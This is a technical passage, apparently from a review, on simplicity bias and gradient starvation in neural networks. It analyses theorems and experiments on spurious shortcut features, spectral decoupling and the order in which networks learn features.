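Morwani and colleagues avoid this difficulty by defining the bias with projections, which amounts to a shuffling test on directions in the input instead of named features. A network f passes the test if f(Px + P⊥x′) ≈ f(x) for any two inputs x and x′ from the data, where P projects onto a small subspace and P⊥ projects onto everything orthogonal to it. A network that passes shows the bias if a separate model can still classify accurately from P⊥x.

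Their main theorem covers a broad family of datasets in which the coordinates are independent once the label is fixed. One coordinate must be linearly separable, with positive examples at γ or above and negative examples at −γ or below. No other coordinate may be linearly separable, but at least one of them must determine the label through a nonlinear rule.

The theorem concerns an infinitely wide network with one hidden layer, in the regime where training changes the hidden units substantially. It assumes cross-entropy loss, infinitely small training steps, γ of at least 1 and some technical conditions. If training converges under these assumptions, every hidden unit ends up pointing along the linear coordinate, in one direction or the other, so the output depends only on that coordinate.

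Morwani and colleagues give a different reason from Shah and colleagues for why the networks ignore the other coordinates. Earlier work had shown that such networks, if they converge, reach the largest output margin possible for hidden units of a fixed size. Morwani and colleagues proved that, for these data, the solution with that margin uses only the linear coordinate. The networks therefore ignore the other coordinates even when they are trained to convergence. A classifier that combined many features could still have a much larger input margin.

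They proved a narrower result for the kernel regime, where the hidden units barely change. It concerns a dataset in which the linear coordinate is ±γ and the others are 0 for negative examples and ±1 for positive ones. If d is large enough and γ is at least 7 but small compared with √d, replacing all the other coordinates never changes the predicted label.

In both theorems, the classes are further apart on the linear coordinate than on any other. In the first, they are at least 2 apart on the linear coordinate and at most 1 apart on any other. In the second, the distances are at least 14 and 1 respectively. Networks also favour larger features, so this difference in size may account for part of the result. It cannot explain all of it, because in the second dataset the other coordinates together separate the classes by √(d − 1), which is more than the linear coordinate does when γ is small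 enough. The slab experiments of Shah and colleagues, where all gaps were equal, also suggest that size is not the whole explanation.

Independence is the more restrictive assumption for natural images. For example, a bird's beak, feet and plumage vary together from species to species, even among waterbirds. The theorem also does not apply when two features, or none, are linearly separable.

### Tests on features from natural images

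Morwani and colleagues then looked for the same pattern in real photographs. They passed the images through a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet, which they kept fixed, and trained a small network with one hidden layer of 100 units on the 2,048 numbers it produced for each image. Imagenette is a set of ten easily distinguished ImageNet classes, and its two-class version contains only photographs of tench (a fish) and English springers (a dog breed).

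| Dataset | Directions kept | Accuracy | Accuracy with the rest replaced | Change in logits | New network trained on the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagenette, two classes | 1 | 93.1% | 89.9% | 29% | 91.4% |
| Imagenette, ten classes | 10 | 79.5% | 75.9% | 34% | 71.9% |
| Waterbirds | 3 | 91.9% | 91.5% | 25% | 89.9% |
| MNIST-CIFAR | 1 | 99.7% | 94.2% | 39% | 99.0% |

A handful of the 2,048 directions nearly determine the predicted label, and in most cases the neglected directions would support almost the same accuracy. The neglect is less complete than in the synthetic data, though. Replacing the neglected directions changed the logits by a quarter or more, whereas shuffling the complex features in Shah and colleagues' experiments left the logits almost unchanged. In the kernel regime, the researchers had to search for suitable directions, and on ten-class Imagenette, replacing all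 but 15 directions still lowered accuracy from 80.0% to 68.3%.

These results also do not establish that the networks rely on a single feature such as shape or background. Any linear classifier for two classes depends on a single direction, which is a weighted sum of its inputs, and that sum can combine hundreds of properties of the image. A network that depends on one direction of the ResNet-50's output may therefore be using the fish's shape, its colour and the angler's hands together. Morwani and colleagues did not test what the directions represent.

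For the same reason, the remaining directions may hold further copies of equally simple information, not more complex features. When the researchers fitted a straight line to each network's decision boundary in two dimensions, the fit was somewhat worse for the second network than for the first (93.2% against 97.3% on Waterbirds, and 95.3% against 96.1% on two-class Imagenette). This suggests a modest difference in complexity, much smaller than the difference between a line and seven slabs.

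The Waterbirds accuracy in the table weights each group by its share of the training data, so the minority groups hardly affect it. The experiment shows that the network trained on that dataset depends on a low-dimensional subspace, but not that this dependence causes the failures on waterbirds over land. Morwani and colleagues used the finding to build an ensemble whose second network trains only on the directions the first one neglects.

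### When the simple feature narrows the choice but does not settle it

In all the experiments so far, the simplest feature could classify most or all of the examples. Du (2023), in *Hierarchical Simplicity Bias of Neural Networks*, studied data in which the simplest feature only narrows the label to a subset of the classes. Training images pair the digit 1 with a photograph of either an automobile or a cat, and the digit 2 with a photograph of either a dog or a truck. The label is the object in the photograph, so the digit only reduces the four possible labels to two.

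Du trained a ResNet-18 on these images and tested it on every combination of digit and object. The network used the digit, the simpler feature, first and the photograph second. It classified 99.73% of the test images with the digit 1 as automobile or cat, whatever the photograph showed. It then chose between those two classes based on the photograph, so it classified 99.00% of the dogs paired with a 1 as cats. Its overall accuracy was 49.24%, compared with 87.75% for a network trained on the photographs alone.

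When Du reversed the roles, so that the digit determined the label and the photograph only narrowed down the possible labels, the network followed the digit 99.24% of the time and largely ignored the photograph. On a dataset with three levels, the network learned in three stages: first a white patch in one corner, then the digit, then the photograph.

Simplicity is not the only reason the network uses the digit. In the training data, the digit separates cats from dogs and automobiles from trucks, which are hard to tell apart in photographs. It does not separate automobiles from cats or dogs from trucks, but those pairs are easy to tell apart. A learner that recognised photographs imperfectly would therefore also give the digit great weight, even with no preference for simple features. Du infers from the networks' behaviour that digits are simpler than photographs, so citing the same behaviour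 as evidence of a simplicity bias would be circular.

Du also retrained the network's last layer on images without the misleading pairing. Accuracy rose to 68.12%, still well below 87.75%, so the last layer's inputs apparently lacked some of the information needed to tell the four objects apart.

Here the network did learn the complex feature, at least well enough to choose between the two labels that the digit left possible. In the noisy linear data of Shah and colleagues, the simple feature was also insufficient, but the networks memorized the exceptions instead. The digit narrows every example to two labels, while the noisy feature determines the label for 90% of examples. Distinguishing a cat from an automobile may also be easier for a convolutional network than learning seven slabs is for a fully connected one. Neither study varied these factors separately, so they do not establish when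 a network with an insufficient shortcut learns the next feature and when it memorizes.

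## How one learned feature weakens the training signal for others

Suppose each input to a linear model consists of two numbers, a·y and b·y, where y is the label, +1 or −1. Each number gives the label without error, and a threshold at zero is enough to read it off. The two features are therefore equally predictive and equally simple, though they may differ in size. With weights w₁ and w₂, the output margin on every example is

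m = a·w₁ + b·w₂.

Under cross-entropy loss, gradient descent changes the two weights at rates a/(1 + exp(m)) and b/(1 + exp(m)), which both shrink as the margin m grows. If the weights start at zero, they stay in the ratio a to b throughout training, and the second feature supplies a fraction b²/(a² + b²) of the margin.

The model reaches 99% confidence at m = 4.6. The second feature contributes 2.30 of that margin if a = b = 1, but only 0.46 if a = 3 and b = 1. Given the second feature alone, the model would be 91% confident in the first case and 61% in the second. The second feature is the same in both cases, and its weight grows equally fast at the start of training. But the larger first feature brings the model to 99% confidence in a fifth of the time, and the second feature's weight has grown much less by then.

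Longer training barely helps. The second weight keeps growing, but slowly, because the margin grows only with the logarithm of training time. With a = 3, the second feature's contribution reaches 2.30 only when the total margin reaches 23, which takes more than 18 million times as long as in the equal-sized case.

Any loss that depends only on the margin changes the weights in the same ratio, so squared error gives the two features the same shares as cross-entropy does. Consistent with this, Hermann and colleagues found that networks trained on squared error also favour the larger feature.

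### Where the term comes from

Tachet des Combes, Pezeshki and colleagues (2018), in *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks*, introduced the term "gradient starvation" for features that differ in frequency. In their setting, every example of one class contains a feature x₁, a fraction r of those examples also contains a feature x₂, and the other class contains neither. Let u and v be a hidden unit's responses to the two features, and let c be its output weight, which is positive. Under cross-entropy loss they change at the rates

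u′ = r·c/(1 + exp(c(u + v))) + (1 − r)·c/(1 + exp(cu)),

v′ = r·c/(1 + exp(c(u + v))).

The rare feature gets a training signal only from examples that also contain the frequent one, and that signal shrinks as u grows because u is in its denominator. Comparing the two rates shows that u always grows at least 1/r times as fast as v, so v never exceeds r·u if the starting weights do not favour the rare feature. With r = 0.1, a network that is 99% confident on examples containing only the frequent feature is at most 61% confident on an example containing only the rare one. If its confidence on the frequent feature rises to 99.99%, the limit for the rare feature rises to 72%.

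A network would learn a rare feature slowly even without interference. To separate the two effects, suppose the rare feature instead occurred by itself in a tenth of the class, and the frequent feature by itself in the rest. With c held fixed, the same kind of equation gives about 91% confidence on the rare feature when the network reaches 99% on the frequent one. Most of the gap between 99% and 61% therefore comes from the two features occurring together.

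The proof also assumes that examples from different classes activate different hidden units from the start. To test the idea on photographs, Tachet des Combes and colleagues compressed the pixel values of 12,500 cat pictures into the darker half of the range and those of 12,500 dog pictures into the brighter half. A standard convolutional network trained on these images classified modified test images with 100% accuracy, but its accuracy on unmodified test images was 43.2%, worse than guessing.

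The researchers concluded that the network used only brightness, and that this most frequent feature had deprived all the others of training signal. The network clearly relied on brightness, but the experiment did not isolate frequency as the reason, because brightness was also simpler than an animal's shape and changed every pixel. Accuracy on the untouched images also does not rule out a weak response to shape that brightness usually overrides. Detecting such a response would require a shuffling test scored by AUC, like the one Shah and colleagues used.

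### A definition for very wide networks

Pezeshki later worked with other researchers on *Gradient Starvation*, which replaces frequency with a more general notion of strength. The analysis concerns the kernel regime, where the logits on the n training examples are a linear function of the weights:

ŷ = Φθ.

Here θ is the change in the weights since the start of training. Row i of Φ contains the derivatives of example i's logit with respect to each weight, measured at the start. Multiplying each row by the example's label gives a matrix YΦ, and YΦθ is then the list of output margins m. A singular value decomposition splits this matrix into

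YΦ = U S Vᵀ.

The paper calls each column of V, which is a direction in weight space, a *feature*. The singular value s_j is the *strength* of feature j. The entry U_ij describes how much of feature j example i contains, and it is positive if the feature points towards the correct label for that example. The network's *response* to feature j is z_j = Σ_i U_ij m_i, a weighted sum of the margins. A property that people would name, such as the background of a photograph, may be spread over many of these features.

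Training minimizes the cross-entropy loss plus weight decay:

Σ_i log(1 + exp(−m_i)) + (λ/2)‖θ‖².

Let q_i = 1/(1 + exp(m_i)), the factor that determines how much example i contributes to the gradient. At the minimum the gradient is zero, so θ must equal the sum of the rows of YΦ, each multiplied by q_i/λ. Substituting this into the margins gives

m = (1/λ) U S² Uᵀ q.

The researchers obtain the same solution by treating the q_i as *dual variables* and maximizing a function of q instead of minimizing the loss over θ. This maximization reaches the same point as ordinary training by a different path, so the theory describes the trained network but not the order in which it learned features.

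The matrix U S² Uᵀ couples the examples, because what the network learns from one example changes the margin on another. The coupling disappears if all features are equally strong, or if each feature occurs in only one example. Otherwise, a change in one feature's strength can affect the response to another. Feature i *starves* feature j if

dz_j*/d(s_i²) < 0,

where the star marks the value at the end of training. In words, making feature i stronger leaves the trained network with a smaller response to feature j.

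The paper's Theorem 2 proves that this happens for two examples and two features, with

U = [√(1−δ²), −δ; δ, √(1−δ²)],

where δ is small and positive and feature 1 is the stronger. Example 1 consists mostly of feature 1 and example 2 mostly of feature 2, but example 2 also contains a little of feature 1. The response to feature 2 is approximately

z₂* ≈ (s₂²/λ)(q₂ − δq₁).

Strengthening feature 1 raises the margin on example 2, which lowers q₂ and therefore the response to feature 2. It also lowers q₁, which raises that response. But q₁ changes less for a given change in margin because the margin on example 1 is already larger, so the response to feature 2 falls overall.

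The theorem gives the direction of the effect but not its size. The paper illustrates the effect with two data points for which the entries of U are 0.8 and 0.6 in absolute value, s₂ = 2, and s₁ ranges from 2 to 6. Solving the equations above for λ = 1 shows that the response to feature 1 rises from 1.46 to 3.62 as s₁ increases, while the response to feature 2 falls from 0.21 to 0.16. Tripling the strength of feature 1 therefore reduces the response to feature 2 by about a quarter.

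The result also depends on δ being positive, which means that the strong feature points towards the correct label on both examples. If it pointed towards the wrong label on example 2, δ would be negative, the derivative in the proof would change sign, and strengthening feature 1 would increase the response to feature 2. In Waterbirds, the strong feature points towards the wrong label on minority images. The theorem therefore applies better to a shortcut that agrees with the label throughout the training data than to one with exceptions.

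In the kernel regime, training can give a feature little weight but cannot prevent it from forming. Networks that learn their features during training need a separate analysis. The researchers say that all their experiments used such networks, so the theorem does not strictly cover those experiments.

### Strength is not simplicity

A feature can be strong because it is large or because it occurs in many examples. Adding copies of the images that contain a feature makes that feature stronger but no simpler. A single faint pixel that always matches the label is about as simple as a feature can be, yet it is weak.

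Starvation therefore helps to explain why a network neglects other features once one dominates, but not why the dominant feature should be the simplest. For that, networks must also respond more strongly to simple features from the outset. The slab experiments of Shah and colleagues suggest that they do, because neither size nor frequency can explain the preference for simple features in those experiments. *Gradient Starvation* cites earlier work that also suggests this, in which networks learned slowly varying functions before rapidly varying ones, but its theorem takes feature strengths as given.

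More recent papers use the term more broadly. *The Conflict Between Logic and Memory* (2026) applies it whenever learning one predictive feature inhibits learning another. *Syntax vs. Semantics* (2026) applies it to transformers, approximating the loss by a quadratic function. The loss curves more steeply along directions related to syntax than along those related to meaning, so the gradient is larger along the syntactic directions and the model learns syntax faster. In this approximation, however, progress along one direction does not reduce the gradient along another, so the semantic directions would be just as slow to learn if the syntactic ones were absent.

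Two other papers from 2026 describe mechanisms closer to the original one. *Grokking as Structural Inference* (2026) shows how memorization can weaken the training signal. The later layers of a transformer can memorize the training data before its attention layer, which determines what information to combine, has learned the right structure. The paper proves that the gradient reaching the attention scores is bounded by a quantity that depends on the square root of the loss and on how sharply the later layers respond to their input. This bound shrinks as memorization lowers the loss, provided that the later layers' sensitivity does not grow too fast.

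*Beyond the Aggregation Dilemma* (2026) measures gradients in models that combine images with another kind of data. Once the dominant kind of data had reduced the shared loss, the gradient reaching the image-processing part of the model shrank. Adding auxiliary losses to the shared loss kept the gradients for both kinds of data large. These measurements are more direct evidence of gradient starvation than a drop in test accuracy, but they concern two kinds of input rather than two features of one image.

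### Spectral decoupling

To counter starvation, *Gradient Starvation* proposes *spectral decoupling*, which replaces weight decay with a penalty on the squared logits:

Σ_i log(1 + exp(−m_i)) + (λ/2) Σ_i ŷ_i².

Since labels are ±1, ŷ_i² equals m_i². If the network has enough weights to set every training logit independently, setting the gradient to zero now gives

λm_i = 1/(1 + exp(m_i)).

The equation for each training example no longer contains U, S or terms from other examples, so every example ends with the same margin. For λ = 0.01, this margin is about 3.36, which corresponds to 97% confidence. The response to feature j is this margin multiplied by Σ_i U_ij, so it depends on how consistently the feature agrees with the label but not on the strength of any feature.

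The method works because the size of the logits depends on the strengths. In the notation above, ‖ŷ‖² = ‖S Vᵀθ‖², so the penalty is greatest for strong directions and offsets their advantage. The paper also explains this intuitively. A network can reduce its loss on an example by relying more on a feature it already uses or by learning a new one. Relying more on the old feature also enlarges the logits of all the other examples that contain it, which increases the penalty.

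The result holds at the end of training. Before then, ordinary gradient descent still learns weak features more slowly, so a network may not have learned them if training stops early.

The penalty also cannot remove starvation between features that do not vary separately across the training examples. In the opening example, the two numbers always occur in the same proportion, so the decomposition treats them as a single feature. The squared logit depends only on their combined margin, and its gradient changes both weights in the ratio a to b. With a = 3 and b = 1, spectral decoupling limits the margin, but the second number still contributes only a tenth of it.

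### The original experiments

The paper's clearest demonstration of starvation uses the *two-moons* dataset, two crescent-shaped groups of points in a plane. When no straight line separated the crescents, a network with 500 hidden units learned a curved boundary that used both coordinates. The researchers then shifted the points slightly so that a straight line could separate them, with a gap of 0.1. The network now relied on the horizontal coordinate alone, and its boundary passed very close to some of the points. Weight decay, dropout, batch normalization, a different optimizer and longer training did not restore the curved boundary. Spectral decoupling did, and it also increased the distance between the boundary and the nearest points.

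This is good evidence for the mechanism because the shift made the horizontal coordinate sufficient on its own but left the vertical coordinate as informative as before.

The effects are larger for images but harder to interpret. In the table, perturbed images are ones that an adversarial attack has changed by up to 0.05.

| Test | Ordinary training | Spectral decoupling | Settings chosen for |
|---|---|---|---|
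| CIFAR-10, clean images | 92.8% | 92.9% | Average of clean and perturbed accuracy |
| CIFAR-10, perturbed images | 30.1% | 67.7% | Same |
| CIFAR-100, clean images | 69.2% | 70.5% | Same |
| CIFAR-100, perturbed images | 14.3% | 24.9% | Same |
| Colored MNIST, colour reversed | 23.7% | 68.4% | Accuracy in the test environment |
| CelebA, average | 94.6% | 91.6% | Worst-group accuracy |
| CelebA, worst group | 40.4% | 83.2% | Same |

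On CIFAR-10, the penalty more than doubled accuracy under attack without reducing accuracy on clean images. The paper attributes this to the network learning more features, but it tested only one type of attack and did not measure which features the networks learned.

On Colored MNIST, spectral decoupling did about as well as Invariant Risk Minimization (67.1%), without needing separate environments. The network still used colour: on coloured images with no digit, it scored 9.4%, the same as the ordinary network, so it had learned the same misleading association. But its predictions from colour were less confident, and when a digit was present, the response to shape usually outweighed the response to colour. A network trained with Invariant Risk Minimization ignored colour and scored 49.6% on the images with no digit.

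This result is weaker evidence about starvation than it seems. Colour is the more predictive feature in the training data, so balanced learning of both features would not make a classifier follow shape when the two conflict. The network trained with spectral decoupling was 70.0% accurate on its training data, well below what colour alone would give. Neither the training data nor the penalty indicates that colour will become misleading. The researchers introduced that information by tuning the method on the test environment, including the decision to apply the penalty only from step 450. They acknowledge the problem and present the experiment as a probe of how much control the method offers. They also note that ordinary overfitting began at about the same step, so one might be able to choose the starting point without test data.

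For CelebA, the researchers used a variant with the penalty (λ/2)(ŷ − γ)², which pulls the logits towards a target γ instead of zero. They tuned λ and γ separately for blond and dark hair, for four settings in all. Worst-group accuracy was close to the 87.8% of Group DRO, a method from Sagawa and colleagues that uses group labels to minimize the loss on the worst group. It was slightly higher than the 81.2% of Learning from Failure, which trains two networks but needs no group labels.

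Separate targets for the two classes can also make a network more likely to predict "blond", which would raise accuracy on blond men even if the network learned no new feature. Average accuracy fell from 94.6% to 91.6%, which is consistent with this explanation, but group accuracies cannot distinguish it from better feature learning.

### Later tests

In *Evading the Simplicity Bias* (2021), Teney, Abbasnejad and colleagues tested spectral decoupling on a harder version of MNIST-CIFAR. Each image was a collage of four blocks taken from different datasets: a handwritten digit, a house number, an item of clothing and a CIFAR-10 photograph. All four predicted the label. They trained 32 fully connected networks and tested them on images in which only one block still predicted the label.

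Spectral decoupling made no difference on these collages, although a remedy for gradient starvation ought to help when several learnable features predict the label and the network uses only one. The best of the 32 networks trained with it scored 99.1% on handwritten digits and between 49.8% and 50.7% on each of the other blocks, where guessing gives 50%. The same architecture reached 89.7% on house numbers, 77.4% on clothing and 68.7% on photographs when each was the only informative block in training.

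Results on natural images were mixed. Biased Activity Recognition is a dataset of photographs showing six activities, each in a typical place during training and an unusual one at test. Spectral decoupling raised average accuracy on it from 62.0% to 64.3%. Penalties on how sharply the output responds to its input raised accuracy to as much as 63.9%, so the gain may not come from decoupling features. On PACS, which tests whether a network can recognize objects in an unfamiliar visual style, accuracy on paintings was 84.5% with or without spectral decoupling. Teney and colleagues were proposing a competing method, though they report putting substantial effort into tuning the alternatives.

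In the most detailed independent study, *Spectral decoupling for training transferable neural networks in medical imaging*, Pohjonen, Stürenberg and colleagues (2022) trained networks to detect prostate cancer in tissue images. They compared spectral decoupling with weight decay on four test sets that differed increasingly from the training data. Accuracy was higher with spectral decoupling on all four, by 0.35, 1.0, 3.6 and 9.5 percentage points, with the largest gain on images from another hospital.

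Part of that gain probably came from lower sensitivity to the colour of the tissue stain. When the researchers adjusted the stain in the external images to match the training data, the networks trained with weight decay improved by 7.5 points but still did worse than those trained with spectral decoupling. Lower sensitivity to stain is useful in practice, but it does not show that the networks learned additional signs of cancer.

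Pohjonen and colleagues also tested the method on a spurious correlation they created. They added small square cutouts to 25% of the benign training images and 2.5% of the cancerous ones, then reversed the association in the test set by adding cutouts to every cancerous image and no benign ones. Networks trained with weight decay reached 75.2% accuracy, and the plain logit penalty did not improve on this. The variant with four settings reached 83.7%, close to the 87.5% of networks trained without the spurious correlation. However, this required extensive tuning on the test set, and small changes to the settings lowered accuracy considerably.

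In their last experiment, Pohjonen and colleagues trained networks to detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays, using either spectral decoupling or weight decay. In one training set, positive and negative images came from similar sources. In a larger one, most negative images came from a single hospital, so a network could do well by recognizing the hospital. Training on the larger set lowered performance on external images. The area under the ROC curve, which measures how well a model ranks positive cases above negative ones, fell by 0.065 with one method and 0.067 with the other. Pohjonen and colleagues write that spectral decoupling scored higher on both training sets, but in the figures they give in the text, weight decay has the higher scores. This discrepancy doesn't affect their conclusion that spectral decoupling had not prevented shortcut learning. They suggested that the hospital was too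 easy to recognize, and advised removing obvious spurious correlations from the training data.

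## The order in which networks learn shortcut and core features

The kernel-regime account of gradient starvation describes a network at the end of training and treats its hidden features as fixed, so it does not show which feature the network learns first. LaBonte and Muthukumar worked out the order of learning for a small network whose hidden features change. In their task, the core feature is the exclusive-or (XOR) of two inputs, and the shortcut is a third input that usually agrees with the label.

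### A linear shortcut and an XOR core feature

Each input x has d coordinates, all +1 or −1. The label y is +1 if the first two coordinates differ and −1 if they are equal, so y = −x₁x₂. The third coordinate equals y in the majority group and −y in the minority group, which is a fraction λ of the data. The other coordinates are random noise. A threshold on x₃ therefore predicts the label correctly with probability 1 − λ, while no weighted sum of x₁ and x₂ can compute it.

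The network has one hidden layer of p ReLU units:

f(x) = (1/p) Σ_j a_j · ReLU(w_j · x).

All weights start small, and SGD trains both layers on cross-entropy loss with a fresh batch at every step. The analysis tracks two quantities for each hidden unit. The *shortcut weight* is the unit's weight on x₃. The *core weight* is the size of its weights along the direction needed to compute XOR, which is x₁ − x₂ for units with a positive output weight and x₁ + x₂ for units with a negative one. Four units, two along each direction, compute the label exactly.

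### From sign alignment to suppression

In a very short first phase, each unit's shortcut weight takes on the sign of its output weight a. A unit with positive a raises the logit whenever it is active. Since x₃ = +1 usually occurs with the label +1, training increases that unit's shortcut weight, at a rate proportional to |a|(½ − λ). In units with negative a, training decreases the shortcut weight. Some units start with the wrong sign, but a starting weight on any one coordinate is smaller than the output weight by a factor of about √d, so training corrects the sign in about √(log d)/(η√d) steps, where η is the learning rate.

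Once the signs agree, the shortcut weight and the output weight each grow at a rate proportional to the other, so the shortcut weight grows exponentially. After about log log(d)/η further steps, it is much larger than the unit's other weights, and the network's prediction follows x₃ on almost every input.

The core weight grows far less during this time. Neither x₁ nor x₂ correlates with the label on its own, so training pushes a unit towards x₁ − x₂ only to the extent that the unit's weights already point in that direction. The slab weight in the theorem of Shah and colleagues grew slowly for a similar reason. Nothing suppresses the core feature yet, and its weight grows exponentially like the shortcut's, but without the large initial push.

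Suppression begins in the third phase, which takes up most of the training. The output margin is now about +γ on majority examples and −γ on minority examples, where γ is the average squared shortcut weight. At each step the shortcut weight w₃ changes by approximately

η · w₃ · (1 − λ − 1/(1 + e^(−γ))).

As γ increases, the expression in brackets approaches e^(−γ) − λ and growth slows. The bound on the core weight's growth also contains the factor e^(−γ), so a larger margin from the shortcut leaves less signal for learning XOR, an example of gradient starvation in a network that learns its own features.

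### What the theorem requires

The main result, Theorem 3.2, concerns what happens as the dimension d grows. It sets ranges for the learning rate, width, initial weights and batch size, and it requires λ to be much smaller than 1/log d, so the minority share must shrink to zero. For a sufficiently large constant C, with probability at least 1 − d^(−C), training for a number of steps of order log(d)/η then gives

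accuracy on the majority group ≥ 1 − d^(−C),

accuracy on the minority group ≤ d^(−C).

(With larger initial weights, the required number of steps is smaller by a factor of log log d.) Margalit Glasgow had earlier proved that this kind of network learns XOR in about the same number of steps when no shortcut is present, so the failure comes from the shortcut and not from a task too hard for the training budget.

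A shortage of minority examples does not explain the failure either. The theorem requires batches larger than d·log⁶(d)/θ², where θ is the scale of the initial weights. If λ is 1/log²(d), which satisfies the condition, each batch still contains more than d minority examples. The Waterbirds dataset, by contrast, has few waterbirds on land.

The proof uses the condition on λ only to ensure that the shortcut weight keeps growing until γ reaches about log log d, where e^(−γ) is about 1/log d. Growth continues only while e^(−γ) exceeds λ. The first two phases occur without this condition, even when λ is constant, for example when a tenth of the data always contradicts the shortcut.

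### When the minority share stays fixed

With a constant λ, the shortcut weight stops growing at a finite size. LaBonte and Muthukumar analysed this case for a single idealized unit and left the full network as an open problem. In their simplified equations, each group has a loss weight equal to its share of the data times 1/(1 + exp(m)), where m is the group's output margin. The core weight grows in proportion to the sum of the two groups' loss weights, and the shortcut weight grows in proportion to the difference between them.

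The table works these out for λ = 0.1 while the core weight is still negligible.

| Margin from the shortcut, γ | Majority's loss weight | Minority's loss weight | Sum (drives core weight) | Difference (drives shortcut weight) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| 2.2 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.18 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.006 | 0.099 | 0.105 | −0.093 |

The shortcut's margin settles at γ* = log((1 − λ)/λ), which is 2.2 here. At that margin the network is 90% confident in a shortcut that is right 90% of the time, and the majority and minority groups exert equal and opposite gradients on the shortcut weight. If the margin were larger, the minority's gradient would be stronger and the weight would shrink again. The signal for the core feature is almost two thirds smaller than at the start, but it is not zero.

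Lemma 5.1 uses this to calculate when the core weight overtakes the shortcut weight. Starting from the resting point, the core weight grows exponentially at the rate

R(λ) = 2λ(1 − λ)·log((1 − λ)/λ),

and from a small initial value c it reaches the size of the shortcut weight, √γ*, at time

τ* = log(√γ*/c) / R(λ),

where time is the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate. With c = 0.01, the crossing comes at about 12.6 for λ = 0.1 and about 59 for λ = 0.01. At a learning rate of 0.05, these are roughly 250 and 1,180 steps. Cutting the minority share to a tenth thus delays the core feature almost fivefold.

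In this idealization, suppression is a delay. This is consistent with the theorem, which covers a training time of order log d, because the crossing comes much later than that when λ is far below 1/log d. The theorem shows that the network still relies on the shortcut when training stops, but it does not cover longer training.

The lemma is unreliable when the shortcut is weak. It assumes that a unit's output weight equals its shortcut weight, so R(λ) falls to zero as λ approaches one half. The formula gives a crossing time of 10.7 at λ = 0.2 and 21.3 at λ = 0.4. It also implies that a network with no shortcut would never learn XOR, which Glasgow's proof contradicts.

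The simulations also differ from the single-unit account. In networks of ten hidden units with d = 100 and a large enough minority share, the shortcut weights grew and then shrank, and several units with small shortcut weights developed large core weights at around step 500. The network had split into two sets of units, one for each feature, and the shortcut units never lost their shortcut weights completely.

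### Shortcuts of adjustable complexity

*Complexity Matters* (Qiu, Kuang and Goel, 2024) varies the complexity of both the core feature and the shortcut, rather than testing only XOR with a one-coordinate shortcut. Its inputs also consist of +1s and −1s. One group of coordinates determines the label through a core function, a separate group determines the shortcut, and the rest are noise.

In the *parity* version, a feature is the product of its coordinates, and the number of coordinates, called the degree, sets its complexity. The cost of learning a parity grows exponentially with the degree. In the *staircase* version, the feature is the sign of

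x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ + … ,

and learning each term helps with the next, so the cost grows only polynomially.

The researchers trained a two-layer network with 100 hidden units on fresh data. They counted the epochs until its predictions reached a correlation of 0.95 with the core feature (97.5% accuracy) on data where the shortcut was uninformative. The network took longer when the shortcut was simpler or agreed with the label more often. Even a shortcut nearly as complex as the core feature delayed learning. On training sets of limited size, slower learning was also associated with lower final accuracy.

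The shortcut delayed learning of the core feature little until it agreed with the label on about 80% of examples, and then the delay grew quickly. Even at 99% agreement, the network eventually learned the core feature perfectly. A calculation in the paper gives roughly the same pattern. It assumes that part of the network has learned the shortcut and is as confident in it as the data justify. The gradient for the core feature in the rest of the network is then 4λ(1 − λ) times what it would be without a shortcut, where λ is again the minority share. This is the same reduction as in the table above, from 0.50 to 0.18. If learning time were inversely proportional to the gradient, learning the core feature would take 1.6 times as long at 80% agreement, 2.8 times at 90% and 25 times at 99%.

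Qiu and colleagues suggest two further reasons for the sudden rise. One is that the shortcut's gradient exceeds the core feature's at the start of training only if the agreement is high enough. The other is that high agreement makes it harder for gradient descent to unlearn the shortcut.

### Separate units and retained shortcuts

The hidden units in these networks also divided into two sets. In runs with 90% agreement, units that had learned the shortcut kept their weights concentrated on its coordinates, while other units gradually developed large weights on the core coordinates. This happened with parities of degree 4 (shortcut) and 10 (core) and with staircases of degree 7 (shortcut) and 14 (core). For image data, where the features can't be read directly from the weights, the researchers retrained the last layer to predict each feature in turn. Few units had large last-layer weights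 for both features.

The split may be easier in these data than in most photographs. The Boolean features occupy separate coordinates, and in some of the image data the shortcut and the core feature are two pictures placed side by side. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that real features may not separate as cleanly, and they do not prove that the two sets of units stay separate.

The networks also retained the shortcut after learning the core feature. At high agreement, a retrained last layer could still decode the shortcut after extended training, even with regularization. At about 60% agreement, the shortcut became less decodable as the network learned the core feature.

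The loss function explains much of this. Write γ_c for the margin that the core feature contributes and γ_s for the shortcut's contribution. The average loss is

(1 − λ)·log(1 + e^(−γ_c − γ_s)) + λ·log(1 + e^(−γ_c + γ_s)).

For any finite γ_c, the value of γ_s that minimizes this loss is positive, because the shortcut still adds useful confidence on the majority. For large γ_c, the loss is close to e^(−γ_c)·((1 − λ)e^(−γ_s) + λe^(γ_s)), which is minimized at γ_s = ½·log((1 − λ)/λ). This contradicts the paper's statement that the optimal value goes to zero as γ_c grows without limit. At 90% agreement, the best shortcut margin falls from 2.2 to 1.1 as γ_c grows, and no further. A network can retain this much of the shortcut and still classify minority examples correctly if γ_c is larger than γ_s.

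Networks can learn the shortcut and core features in separate phases or at the same time. When the features were parities of very different degree, the network's predictions first matched the shortcut almost completely, and it learned the core feature later. When the features were staircase functions, the network learned parts of both at the same time. The timing matters for methods that use a network's early mistakes to find the minority group.

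Qiu and colleagues report similar learning curves on Waterbirds, a coloured version of MNIST and paired images like those in MNIST-CIFAR. The evidence for photographs is weaker because Waterbirds experiments usually start from a pretrained network. The core feature can often be decoded from such a network before it is trained on Waterbirds, so the learning curve shows when the network starts to use that feature rather than when it learns it.

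### When a stronger shortcut helps

In the results so far, a stronger shortcut slows learning of the core feature. *When Data Imbalance Helps* reports the opposite for some small transformers. The input is a sequence of five integers between 0 and 19, and the label is whether their sum is odd or even. The shortcut is whether the largest integer is odd or even. The training set has 16,384 sequences, and the researchers varied the share of them for which the shortcut gives the right answer.

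They counted a run as successful if, at some checkpoint, the network correctly classified all 2,048 sequences in a test set where the shortcut is always wrong. The table gives the share of 30 random seeds that succeeded.

| Layers and attention heads per layer | Shortcut right in 50% of training data | 70% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| One layer, one head | 33% | 7% | 0% |
| One layer, two heads | 10% | 10% | 3% |
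| Two layers, one head | 10% | 27% | 53% |
| Two layers, two heads | 0% | 43% | 77% |

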